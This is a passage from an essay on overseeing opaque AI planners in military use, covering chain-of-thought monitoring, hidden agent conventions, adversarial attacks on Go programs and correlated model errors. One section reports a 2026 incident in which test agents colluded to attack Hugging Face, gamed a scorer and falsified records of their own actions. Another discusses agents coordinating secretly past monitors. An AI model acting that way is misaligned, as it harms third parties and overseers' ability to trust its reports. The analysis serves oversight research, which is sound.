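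The study closest to military use, *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, has the same gap. Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues built an assistant for the UK's defence research laboratory that guesses an opponent's strategy in StarCraft II. Ten experienced gamers trusted it more with a graph or a written explanation than with neither. Over whole games, the program being explained picked the right strategy out of seven 53 per cent of the time when given full knowledge of the opponent's forces. When it had to rely on estimates of hidden forces, it gave the same answer for every game. Telling users that the model was 68 or 88 per cent accurate hardly changed their trust, which depended more on their experience of using it.

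The best evidence on language models' explanations of their own behavior comes from outside games. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the kinds of question reported separately, their accuracy rose by at most 6 percentage points, and on one kind it fell by 2. With so few participants, the changes in accuracy could be noise, and even the largest gain was much too small to justify the rise in confidence.

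Madumal and colleagues may have got a different result because their explanations contained different information. Their causal diagram described how the agent's four actions led to its goals in every situation, and a simple program using the diagram could predict the agent's action about 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4's explanation of one answer is not guaranteed to apply to the next. Army officers might predict a planning agent better from a tested model of its habits than from its own explanation of each decision.

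### What the log adds for an analyst

An analyst, unlike an opponent, may have access to what an agent wrote in private. Some habits are visible without this text, such as Claude's tendency in Payne's crises to go further than it had signalled. The private text helps more when two plans would have produced the same moves so far. For example, an agent that holds back out of caution looks the same as one that is waiting for a deadline. If the agent's private text mentions the deadline, the analyst has a reason to test whether the agent is waiting for it.

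What the text leaves out is weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the general's preference swayed the choice of road, and the log doesn't mention the preference. If the model credits such an influence 70 per cent of the time, and never credits one that had no effect, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23 per cent

If the model cites it only 35.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in Young's table, the chance falls to 39 per cent. An opponent who saw only the convoy on the northern road would still put the chance at 50 per cent. The log helps in both cases, but an analyst who treated an omission from it as proof would often be wrong.

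An analyst with access to the model can also edit its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest changing a chain of thought and checking whether the final output changes. If a model still recommends the northern road after the analyst deletes its paragraph about the bridges, the bridges were probably not the reason. An opponent can't do this without a copy of the model.

Analysts who rent a model may not be able to read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI has suggested that developers who don't want to show it to users could have a separate model summarise or clean it. An analyst who reads only the summary could miss a warning that was in the original.

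## Plans that form across a group of agents

An analyst can study every move that one agent makes and still miss the plan if other agents hold the rest of it. This can happen when a group relies on a convention, a shared pattern of action or signalling that works only because all the participants follow it. Examples include driving on the left and tapping a soldier on the shoulder as a signal to move. Someone who doesn't know the convention sees ordinary-looking moves produce strange results.

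### A Hanabi hint with a second meaning

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25, and each card played out of order costs one of the team's three lives. Players can use a limited number of hints, each pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank.

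Suppose two agents have learned in training that a colour hint means "play your oldest card". The green stack has reached 1, and one agent's partner holds a green 2 as its oldest card and a blue 4 among its newer ones. The agent hints "blue". The partner plays its oldest card, about which it has learned only that it isn't blue, and the team gets a point. An observer who doesn't know this convention will find nothing wrong with the hint, because it is true and a person might give it to stop the partner from throwing the blue card away. The observer will probably attribute the partner's move to luck.

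The code saves hints, because the agent might otherwise need one hint to show that the card is green and another to show that it is a 2. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a similar example, in which hinting "blue" makes the partner play the first card from the left. Self-play encourages such codes because each agent always plays with a partner that uses the same code.

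An observer who learns the code has nothing left to explain. The moves in Thompson's chess endgame table, by contrast, kept puzzling people even when they could look them up.

Analysts can find simple codes between agents by counting how often each action follows each signal. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did this for hints in the card game Hanabi, using 1,000 games for each of several agents. One agent used a hint of a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card. An agent that had trained separately took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Counting works when each hint usually leads to one action. If the action also depended on the discard pile and the number of hints left, an analyst would need many more games and a good guess about what to count.

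### Pairing agents that trained apart

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network's design and its random starting point. They then compared how well agents played with the partner they had trained with and with agents that had learned separately by the same method. These are the average scores out of 25:

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
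|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An overseer who saw only the scores with training partners would think the four methods equally good.

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and get paid only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but two that trained apart match only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so strangers do best to choose it and earn 0.9.

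In Hanabi, the colours are like the nine equal levers, because swapping them all around leaves the game unchanged. During training, Other-Play therefore shuffles the colours separately for each agent. In symbols, it looks for the policy *π* that maximises

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))

where *J* is the team's expected score, *π*¹ and *π*² are the two players' parts of the policy, and *φ* is a random relabelling. If the agents try to use "blue" to mean "play your oldest card", the hint will arrive as blue only one time in five, so the code is useless. A code in which any colour means "play your oldest card" survives the shuffling. Hu and colleagues found one like it in an Other-Play agent, which used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

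Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its results with other machines poorly predicted its results with people. None of the players knew how the agents had been trained, and practice might have narrowed the gap.

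Hu and colleagues say the Other-Play agent uses colour hints in a way that is not typical of experienced players but is easy to understand. This is their own impression from playing with the agent, but it suggests that a convention can be unusual without being obscure.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further by training agents to interpret a partner's hint as if the partner had followed a fixed policy. At the first level that policy is random, so the hint carries only its literal meaning. Agents at this level use no conventions, which should make their hints the easiest for an observer to read. In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored an average of 17.36 in teams of separately trained agents and 12.18 in teams with a program that imitates people. Off-Belief agents at every level scored higher than Other-Play agents when teamed with the imitation program.

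All these tests use separate training runs to stand in for separate developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this assumption by making 22 versions of an Other-Play program for Yokai, another cooperative game, and training each one eight times. They discarded the half of the versions that played badly. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This is encouraging, but a single team wrote all the versions, and real developers might not agree on a method.

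Other-Play also requires developers to know in advance which features of a game are interchangeable. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) avoided this requirement by rewarding agents more strongly for random play during training. In Hanabi, the separately trained agents became almost fully compatible. In Yokai, a reward large enough to bring all the agents to the same policy made them play extremely badly.

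### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy players are rivals who need temporary allies, and in the no-press version they cannot send messages. One player's army can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if the other player orders exactly that attack on the same turn. Players have to judge from earlier moves who is likely to cooperate.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent named DORA by self-play, without data from human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, DORA was strong among copies of itself, but a single DORA playing with six agents that had learned from human games won less than an equal share. An agent that had learned from human games also did badly among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the game probably has several equilibria, each a set of habits that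 works well as long as all the players share it.

One response is to penalise an agent for straying from human play. Researchers first train a network on human games to estimate *τ*(*a*), the probability that a person would choose action *a*. The agent then looks for a policy *π* that maximises

Σ *π*(*a*) *u*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*))

where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a* and both sums run over all the available actions. The first sum is the policy's expected payoff. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly like the human model and grows as the agent favours actions that people seldom choose. The number *λ* sets how much this matters. DeepNash's training used a similar log ratio, but compared the agent with an earlier version of itself.

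The policy that maximises this quantity gives each action a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*u*(*a*)/*λ*)

Suppose an agent has two possible orders, and the less usual one would gain it an extra tenth of the points in the game. The table gives the probability that the agent chooses this better order, depending on how often people choose it:

| *λ* | If people choose it 10% of the time | If people choose it 0.01% of the time |
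|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 69% |

The higher *λ* is, the more the agent plays like a person and the less weight it gives to its payoff. At 0.02, the agent readily plays a better move if one person in ten would have played it, but almost never if only one in 10,000 would have. Google estimated the chance of a person playing AlphaGo's move 37 at one in 10,000.

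Bakhtin and colleagues tested the approach in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Two versions of their agent Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on a rating that also accounted for opponents' strength.

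### What human-like play costs

The penalty would keep an agent from playing some excellent moves, though in the tournament the benefit of fitting in with people evidently outweighed that loss. The method also needs a large collection of human games, and no army has a comparable record of campaigns. A model of human behaviour built from a small or outdated record would pull the agent towards old habits, including bad ones.

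The penalty makes agents more compatible with people, but makes their plans only a little more readable. The agent's moves should surprise people less often, because it seldom plays anything they would not. But it may choose a familiar move based on calculations that no person could repeat, and the network that imitates people is no easier to interpret than any other. The tournament measured points and did not test whether the human players could predict or explain what Diplodocus was doing.

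Familiar moves can help hide a plan. An agent that intends to attack an ally in three turns does best to act friendly until then. A penalty for departing from human play does not discourage this, because people do it too. Cicero, whose planner used this kind of penalty, still broke promises.

### A machine teammate in Avalon

People have also done well with a teammate that learned without data from human games. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, an agent that plays the hidden-role game Avalon. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know one another, and one Resistance player, Merlin, knows everyone's role. The other two Resistance players must work out who is on their side. In each round, the players vote on which two or three of them to send on a mission, and any Spy who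 goes may secretly make it fail. The Resistance wins if three missions succeed, unless a Spy called the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

DeepRole played on a popular Avalon website in games that mixed people and agents. Serrino and colleagues found that it did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent.

The structure of Avalon may explain why self-play did less harm there than in Hanabi. In Hanabi, every copy of an agent is on the same side, so a private code helps the whole team. In Avalon, DeepRole practised against Spies that were also copies of DeepRole and would have understood any code the Resistance used. The rules of Avalon also fix the meaning of much of the evidence, since a failed mission proves that a Spy took part. DeepRole did not use chat, which human players normally use to accuse one another and defend themselves, so this result is not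 evidence about machine teammates that talk.

DeepRole also keeps a record of its beliefs that a person can read. There are 60 ways to assign the roles, and it gives each one a probability:

belief in an assignment ∝ starting probability × consistency × probability of the moves so far

The consistency term is 0 if the assignment contradicts what has happened and 1 otherwise. Suppose two players go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a Spy, which rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. If the moves provide no other evidence, the chance that each of the two is a Spy rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and the chance for each of the other three falls to 29 per cent. DeepRole then adjusts these figures by how likely its own strategy would have been to make each player's moves. This adjustment could mislead it about a person who plays very differently.

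An observer can therefore see whom DeepRole suspects and how strongly. These suspicions explain many of its votes, though perhaps not the exact team it proposes. The network that evaluates positions also has a readable layer, which estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment. When Serrino and colleagues replaced that layer with a less readable one, the network needed more training data and made larger errors. The readable design worked better here, although Michie expected designers to give up some performance to get a system that people could follow. Listing every assignment was possible because there are only 60, but Stratego has too many arrangements to list.

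### Monitoring a whole group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Hanabi agents with clashing codes are an example of miscoordination, because they share a goal but fail to achieve it. Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge do not want. It can be harder for an overseer to recognise, because good teamwork usually means a system is working.

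According to the report, developers mostly test agents in isolation, but agents that each seem safe alone can behave harmfully when they interact. Overseers therefore need to test and monitor groups as well as individual agents. Researchers are also studying whether agents can coordinate secretly through messages or actions that look innocent to a monitor. Reading messages would not reveal coordination that happens only through movement, as in Grupen's simulated chase.

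### What investigators learned about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

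Wijk and colleagues give a fairly detailed account of the motive. Mistakes in the test made many of the tasks impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. That was a reasonable guess from the attack alone, but the real motive was hard to infer from outside because it depended on the agents' false belief that the scorer read transcripts.

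The investigators could also describe how the agents organised themselves. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that led back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An overseer who watched only one of these agents might well have taken its behaviour for a malfunction.

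The agents invented conventions as they went along. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared work, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and other agents adopted it. The investigators could follow its spread because one of those agents wrote in its chain of thought that it would use the new convention.

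Unlike the Hanabi codes, these conventions used English words and abbreviations, so a person could at least begin to read them. But agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a METR employee who was not involved in the report saying the agents developed "their own dialect".

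### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

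The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, worries that future investigations will be harder, according to Mother Jones.

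The causes remain largely unknown. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and in their chains of thought they gave helping their peers as one reason for joining in. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigators could not test this because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved after the incident, so the investigators could not change one detail and see whether the model would behave differently. According to The Decoder, METR had previously argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

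OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In most of the messages on the board, agents shared ways to cheat, often in abbreviated but recognisable English. Anyone who had looked at the board that week might not have understood the whole plan, but would have seen enough to stop the test.

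## Checking and approving a plan that nobody can explain

Spotting open talk of cheating on a message board is much easier than judging a strange but possibly brilliant plan. A commander has to assess such a plan without being able to explain why it would work. The planner's past record is the obvious evidence, but a planner with a superb record can still have a gross weakness that the record doesn't show.

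### A superhuman program that loses to bad play

Few planners will ever have a better record than KataGo, the Go program that analysts used to review AlphaGo's move 37. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against it and studied with it since 2019, and it was far stronger than any of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes an agent that beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. The agent trained by playing repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

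In those 1,000 games KataGo made 4,096 search visits per move, each one a pass down its tree of possible futures. Wang and colleagues estimate that this much search makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

The attacking agent loses to amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, which the agent then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. Hill and Blair want planning systems to report their confidence to commanders, but KataGo's confidence would not have helped here.

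People can use the trick too. One member of the team, described in the paper as a Go expert, studied the agent's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the team's later work, describes the people who can do this as "human amateurs", which is accurate only if it means strong amateurs.

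KataGo's record accurately showed how the program performed against opponents who were trying to play good Go. For years nobody tried any other approach against it, but an enemy in wartime has strong reason to.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where a player was building a ring of stones. The program soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games with a slightly different ring.

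Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program from a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older type of network that KataGo used. These are the results of ring attacks on each defended program:

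| Defended program | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table failed against an attacker trained to beat it. The rows do not show a trend, because both the programs and the attackers differ from row to row.

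Tseng and colleagues found another weakness. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo gives its opponent two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from capturing one back. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The gift was a mistake, but an observer who had learned from move 37 to respect odd moves by superhuman programs might have looked for a deep purpose in it.

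A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains why the repairs do not last. Rings rarely form when the program plays itself, and they vary in size, in how their stones connect and in what they enclose. KataGo learns to handle the rings it has practised on but does not generalise well to others, whereas a person who has understood the idea can apply it to all of them.

KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The update notes on KataGo's training site report that these are stronger than earlier networks, but do not mention ring attacks. The earlier transformer program was also vulnerable to these attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone.

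### Trusting a plan because several systems agree

Hill and Blair propose cross-checks modeled on those used in artillery, where crews fire only when two independently calculated solutions match within a tolerance. Several independently built AIs would work on the same military problem. If the AIs agree, their recommendation goes to the commander. If they differ, a person investigates, because the disagreement may reveal bad data or a hidden bias.

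A gun has essentially one correct setting for a given target, whereas a military problem may have several good answers. In the game with two targets worth 3 and 1, a perfect attacker strikes the cheaper target three times in four, at random. Two perfect attackers working separately would choose the same target with probability

(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 per cent

The two systems would therefore disagree more than a third of the time even if neither was faulty. Comparing the probabilities behind their choices would avoid these false alarms, provided the systems can output those probabilities.

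Cross-checking also works badly for the plans that worry Hill and Blair most. Suppose one of three systems finds a plan like Grant's for Vicksburg and the other two recommend something conventional. Because the systems disagree, a human officer has to decide before a deadline, and might doubt the unusual plan as Sherman doubted Grant's. It would be better to ask the other two systems to evaluate the unusual plan, since it is often easier to see that a plan works than to think of it.

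How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Say each system judges whether a plan will work and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability

0.1³ = 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that half of each system's errors come from one flaw that all three share. The flaw misleads all of them in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, each errs separately with some probability *e*, which has to bring its total errors up to 10 per cent:

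0.05 + 0.95*e* = 0.10, which gives *e* ≈ 0.053

The probability that all three are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5 per cent

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three agree | 73% | 86% |
| Chance of error when all three agree | 0.14% | 5.8% |

A commander who trusted a single system would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Unanimous agreement between systems with a shared flaw cuts that risk by only about two-fifths, and adding a fourth or a tenth system with the same flaw would not bring the chance that all are wrong below 5 per cent. The shared flaw also makes the systems agree more often, so a human is called in about half as often, and an army might well take that as a sign that the systems are working.

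Go programs have already failed in this way. Players have used ring attacks to beat at least six separately built programs, some from Chinese companies and some from open-source projects. Wang and colleagues' agent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the common cause is self-play, because an agent that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore odd positions. If so, an army would gain little by buying its planners from different companies that all train them through self-play.

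### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Had they picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

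Models from the same company tended to share more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made them and how they were designed. An army that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

The 60 per cent figure does not fit directly into the calculation for three systems, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often both are wrong. Part of it may also reflect questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too.

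Forecasting is closer to what a planner does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether events would happen, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. A correlation of 1 would mean the errors rise and fall exactly together. Some models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which could distort the results.

These correlations also exaggerate how much the models share a flaw. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, even if neither had copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two models can agree often just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones.

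That objection matters to anyone trying to fix the models, because different training data would help with a shared bias but not with a question that is hard for everyone. It matters less to the commander. If three planners all misjudge an enemy, their agreement is equally dangerous whether the cause was misleading evidence or a falsehood they had all learned.

Using one model to grade another's plans has a related problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for judging others, the judge overrated less accurate models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers, which would be hard to find for military plans.

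### Attacking the plan

Testers can train an agent to defeat the plan in simulation instead of asking another planner to assess it. They hold the plan fixed, including its responses to enemy actions, and nobody has to understand why it was supposed to work. If the agent succeeds, its games show the commander a specific way to lose, as the records of the ring attack did for Go players.

Although a successful attack is strong evidence against a plan, at least within the simulator, a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound. KataGo faced varied human and computer opponents for years before anyone trained an agent specifically to beat it, and new attacks then beat each repaired version. Training an attacker can also take a long time. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker needed the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. An army could shorten that by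 using many processors at once, but perhaps not to a few hours.

The enemy can run the same test if it has a copy of the planner. It may not need a copy, since Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could practise on a public system and use what it learned against a secret one.

### Changing the simulator's assumptions

A plan can also survive every simulated enemy because the simulator is wrong. The advantage of Eurisko's ships with 101 crew depended on a quirk in how the game counted casualties. Testers can look for such dependence by changing one assumption at a time and running the plan again.

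Suppose a plan sends a tank column over a bridge with a simulated limit of 70 tonnes. The testers lower the limit step by step and find that the plan fails below 62 tonnes. They still may not know why the planner chose that route, but they can now ask an engineer whether the real bridge can carry 62 tonnes. The answer would help a commander more than knowing that the plan succeeded in 94 per cent of simulations.

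Twenty assumptions with only two possible values each make over a million versions of the simulation, so testers have to choose which ones to run. They may also fail to list the assumption that matters. For example, OpenAI's researchers knew their hide-and-seek simulator well but did not notice that agents could ride boxes in it.

### Limiting what a plan may do

A third approach is to accept that the plan may be wrong and limit the damage it can do. A commander might forbid attacks on certain targets, require a reserve, or approve only the first stage until its results are known. An officer can check whether a plan obeys these rules by reading it. Rules about results, such as a maximum number of casualties, are harder to enforce because they depend on the simulator's predictions.

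KataGo provides a small test of such rules. Wang and colleagues' first attack got the program to pass its turn while it was losing, which ended the game. They then forbade KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this restricted version. The restricted version was also nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it. But when they trained a new attacker against the restricted version, it found the ring attack, which they had not anticipated and the rule did nothing to prevent.

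In war, a rule may also forbid the best plan. "Never abandon your supply line" was orthodox in 1863 and would have ruled out Grant's march. Rules that limit how much a commander stakes on a plan have less of this problem, because they reduce the losses if the plan fails without restricting what kind of plan it is. But some plans can't be tried on a small scale. Grant could not have sent a tenth of his army to see whether the march would work.

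### US Air Force trials of machine-made plans

In DASH-2, the second of its 2025 experiments, the US Air Force tested AI tools on an ordinary planning problem, matching weapons to targets. Teams had two weeks to build the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. According to Major General Robert Claude, not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather.

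The Air Force's own account is more positive, as TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also notes. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since human staff make mistakes too. Henley mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

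Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. If 70 per cent were valid, more than 1,800 would be faulty, and subtle faults take longer than a minute to find. If staff review only some of the solutions, they need the software to choose which ones, and nobody has checked that choice.

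Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, DASH-3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The tool took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' usual training and deliberately put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the programs received the same 20 or so pages of background documents, but the company with the best tool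 had reformatted all the data and rewritten the text so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The trial also compares the best of several tools with people in general. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from picking the winner afterwards. The simulation also did not fully include weather. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the trial was not well suited to catching the kind of mistake Claude had described.

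Even a perfect version of this trial would provide little evidence about strange plans, because it measured whether a plan was tactically valid. Evaluators applying the standards of 1863 would probably have failed Grant's plan. A tool can score 97 per cent by reliably producing plans that any competent officer would recognise as sound. That is useful to a busy staff, and it suggests that machine-made plans at this level are mostly not opaque.

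A larger trial followed in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions were faster and that analysis of the data was still under way in July.

### How people respond to a machine's recommendation

Armies worry both that officers will reject good advice from machines and that they will accept bad advice. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that simulated a crisis over Taiwan and found that leaders were slow to act on an AI's recommendations because they stopped to question its logic. Hill and Blair treat the delay as a problem, but the leaders were right to ask questions if doing so would sometimes have caught a serious error.

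The opposite failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in a 2024 experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for officers could therefore increase over-reliance. But the participants were members of the public doing a simple task with a right answer, and experienced commanders might behave differently.

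Ordinary learning could also push officers towards accepting every plan. Suppose 97 of every 100 plans are good, and an officer catches half of the bad ones but wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. Per 100 plans, the officer rejects about 1.5 bad ones and 9.7 good ones, so nearly seven out of eight rejections are mistakes. An officer who hears how each rejection turned out will learn to stop rejecting plans. Something similar happened to the operators at the Dutch steel mill.

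Trust rose during DASH-3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this made her trust the system more. Treating such a plan as a draft to finish seems sensible, so long as officers still do so when they are tired and the missing part is hard to see. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The Air Force would learn more by secretly planting faulty plans among the good ones and counting how many its officers catch than by surveying how comfortable they feel.

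AI models may act too fast for people to check their plans. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments whose AI models trade dozens of moves a day while leaders become "helpless observers", afraid to take back control. He bases this partly on his own experiments with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which he admits are anecdotal. Forty-eight moves a day would leave half an hour for each, longer than the staff in DASH-3 took to write a plan. People could veto moves at that pace, but they could not test each one by attacking it in simulation or follow how the moves fitted together. The danger would be much greater if the models answered each other in seconds.

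### What US and NATO rules ask for

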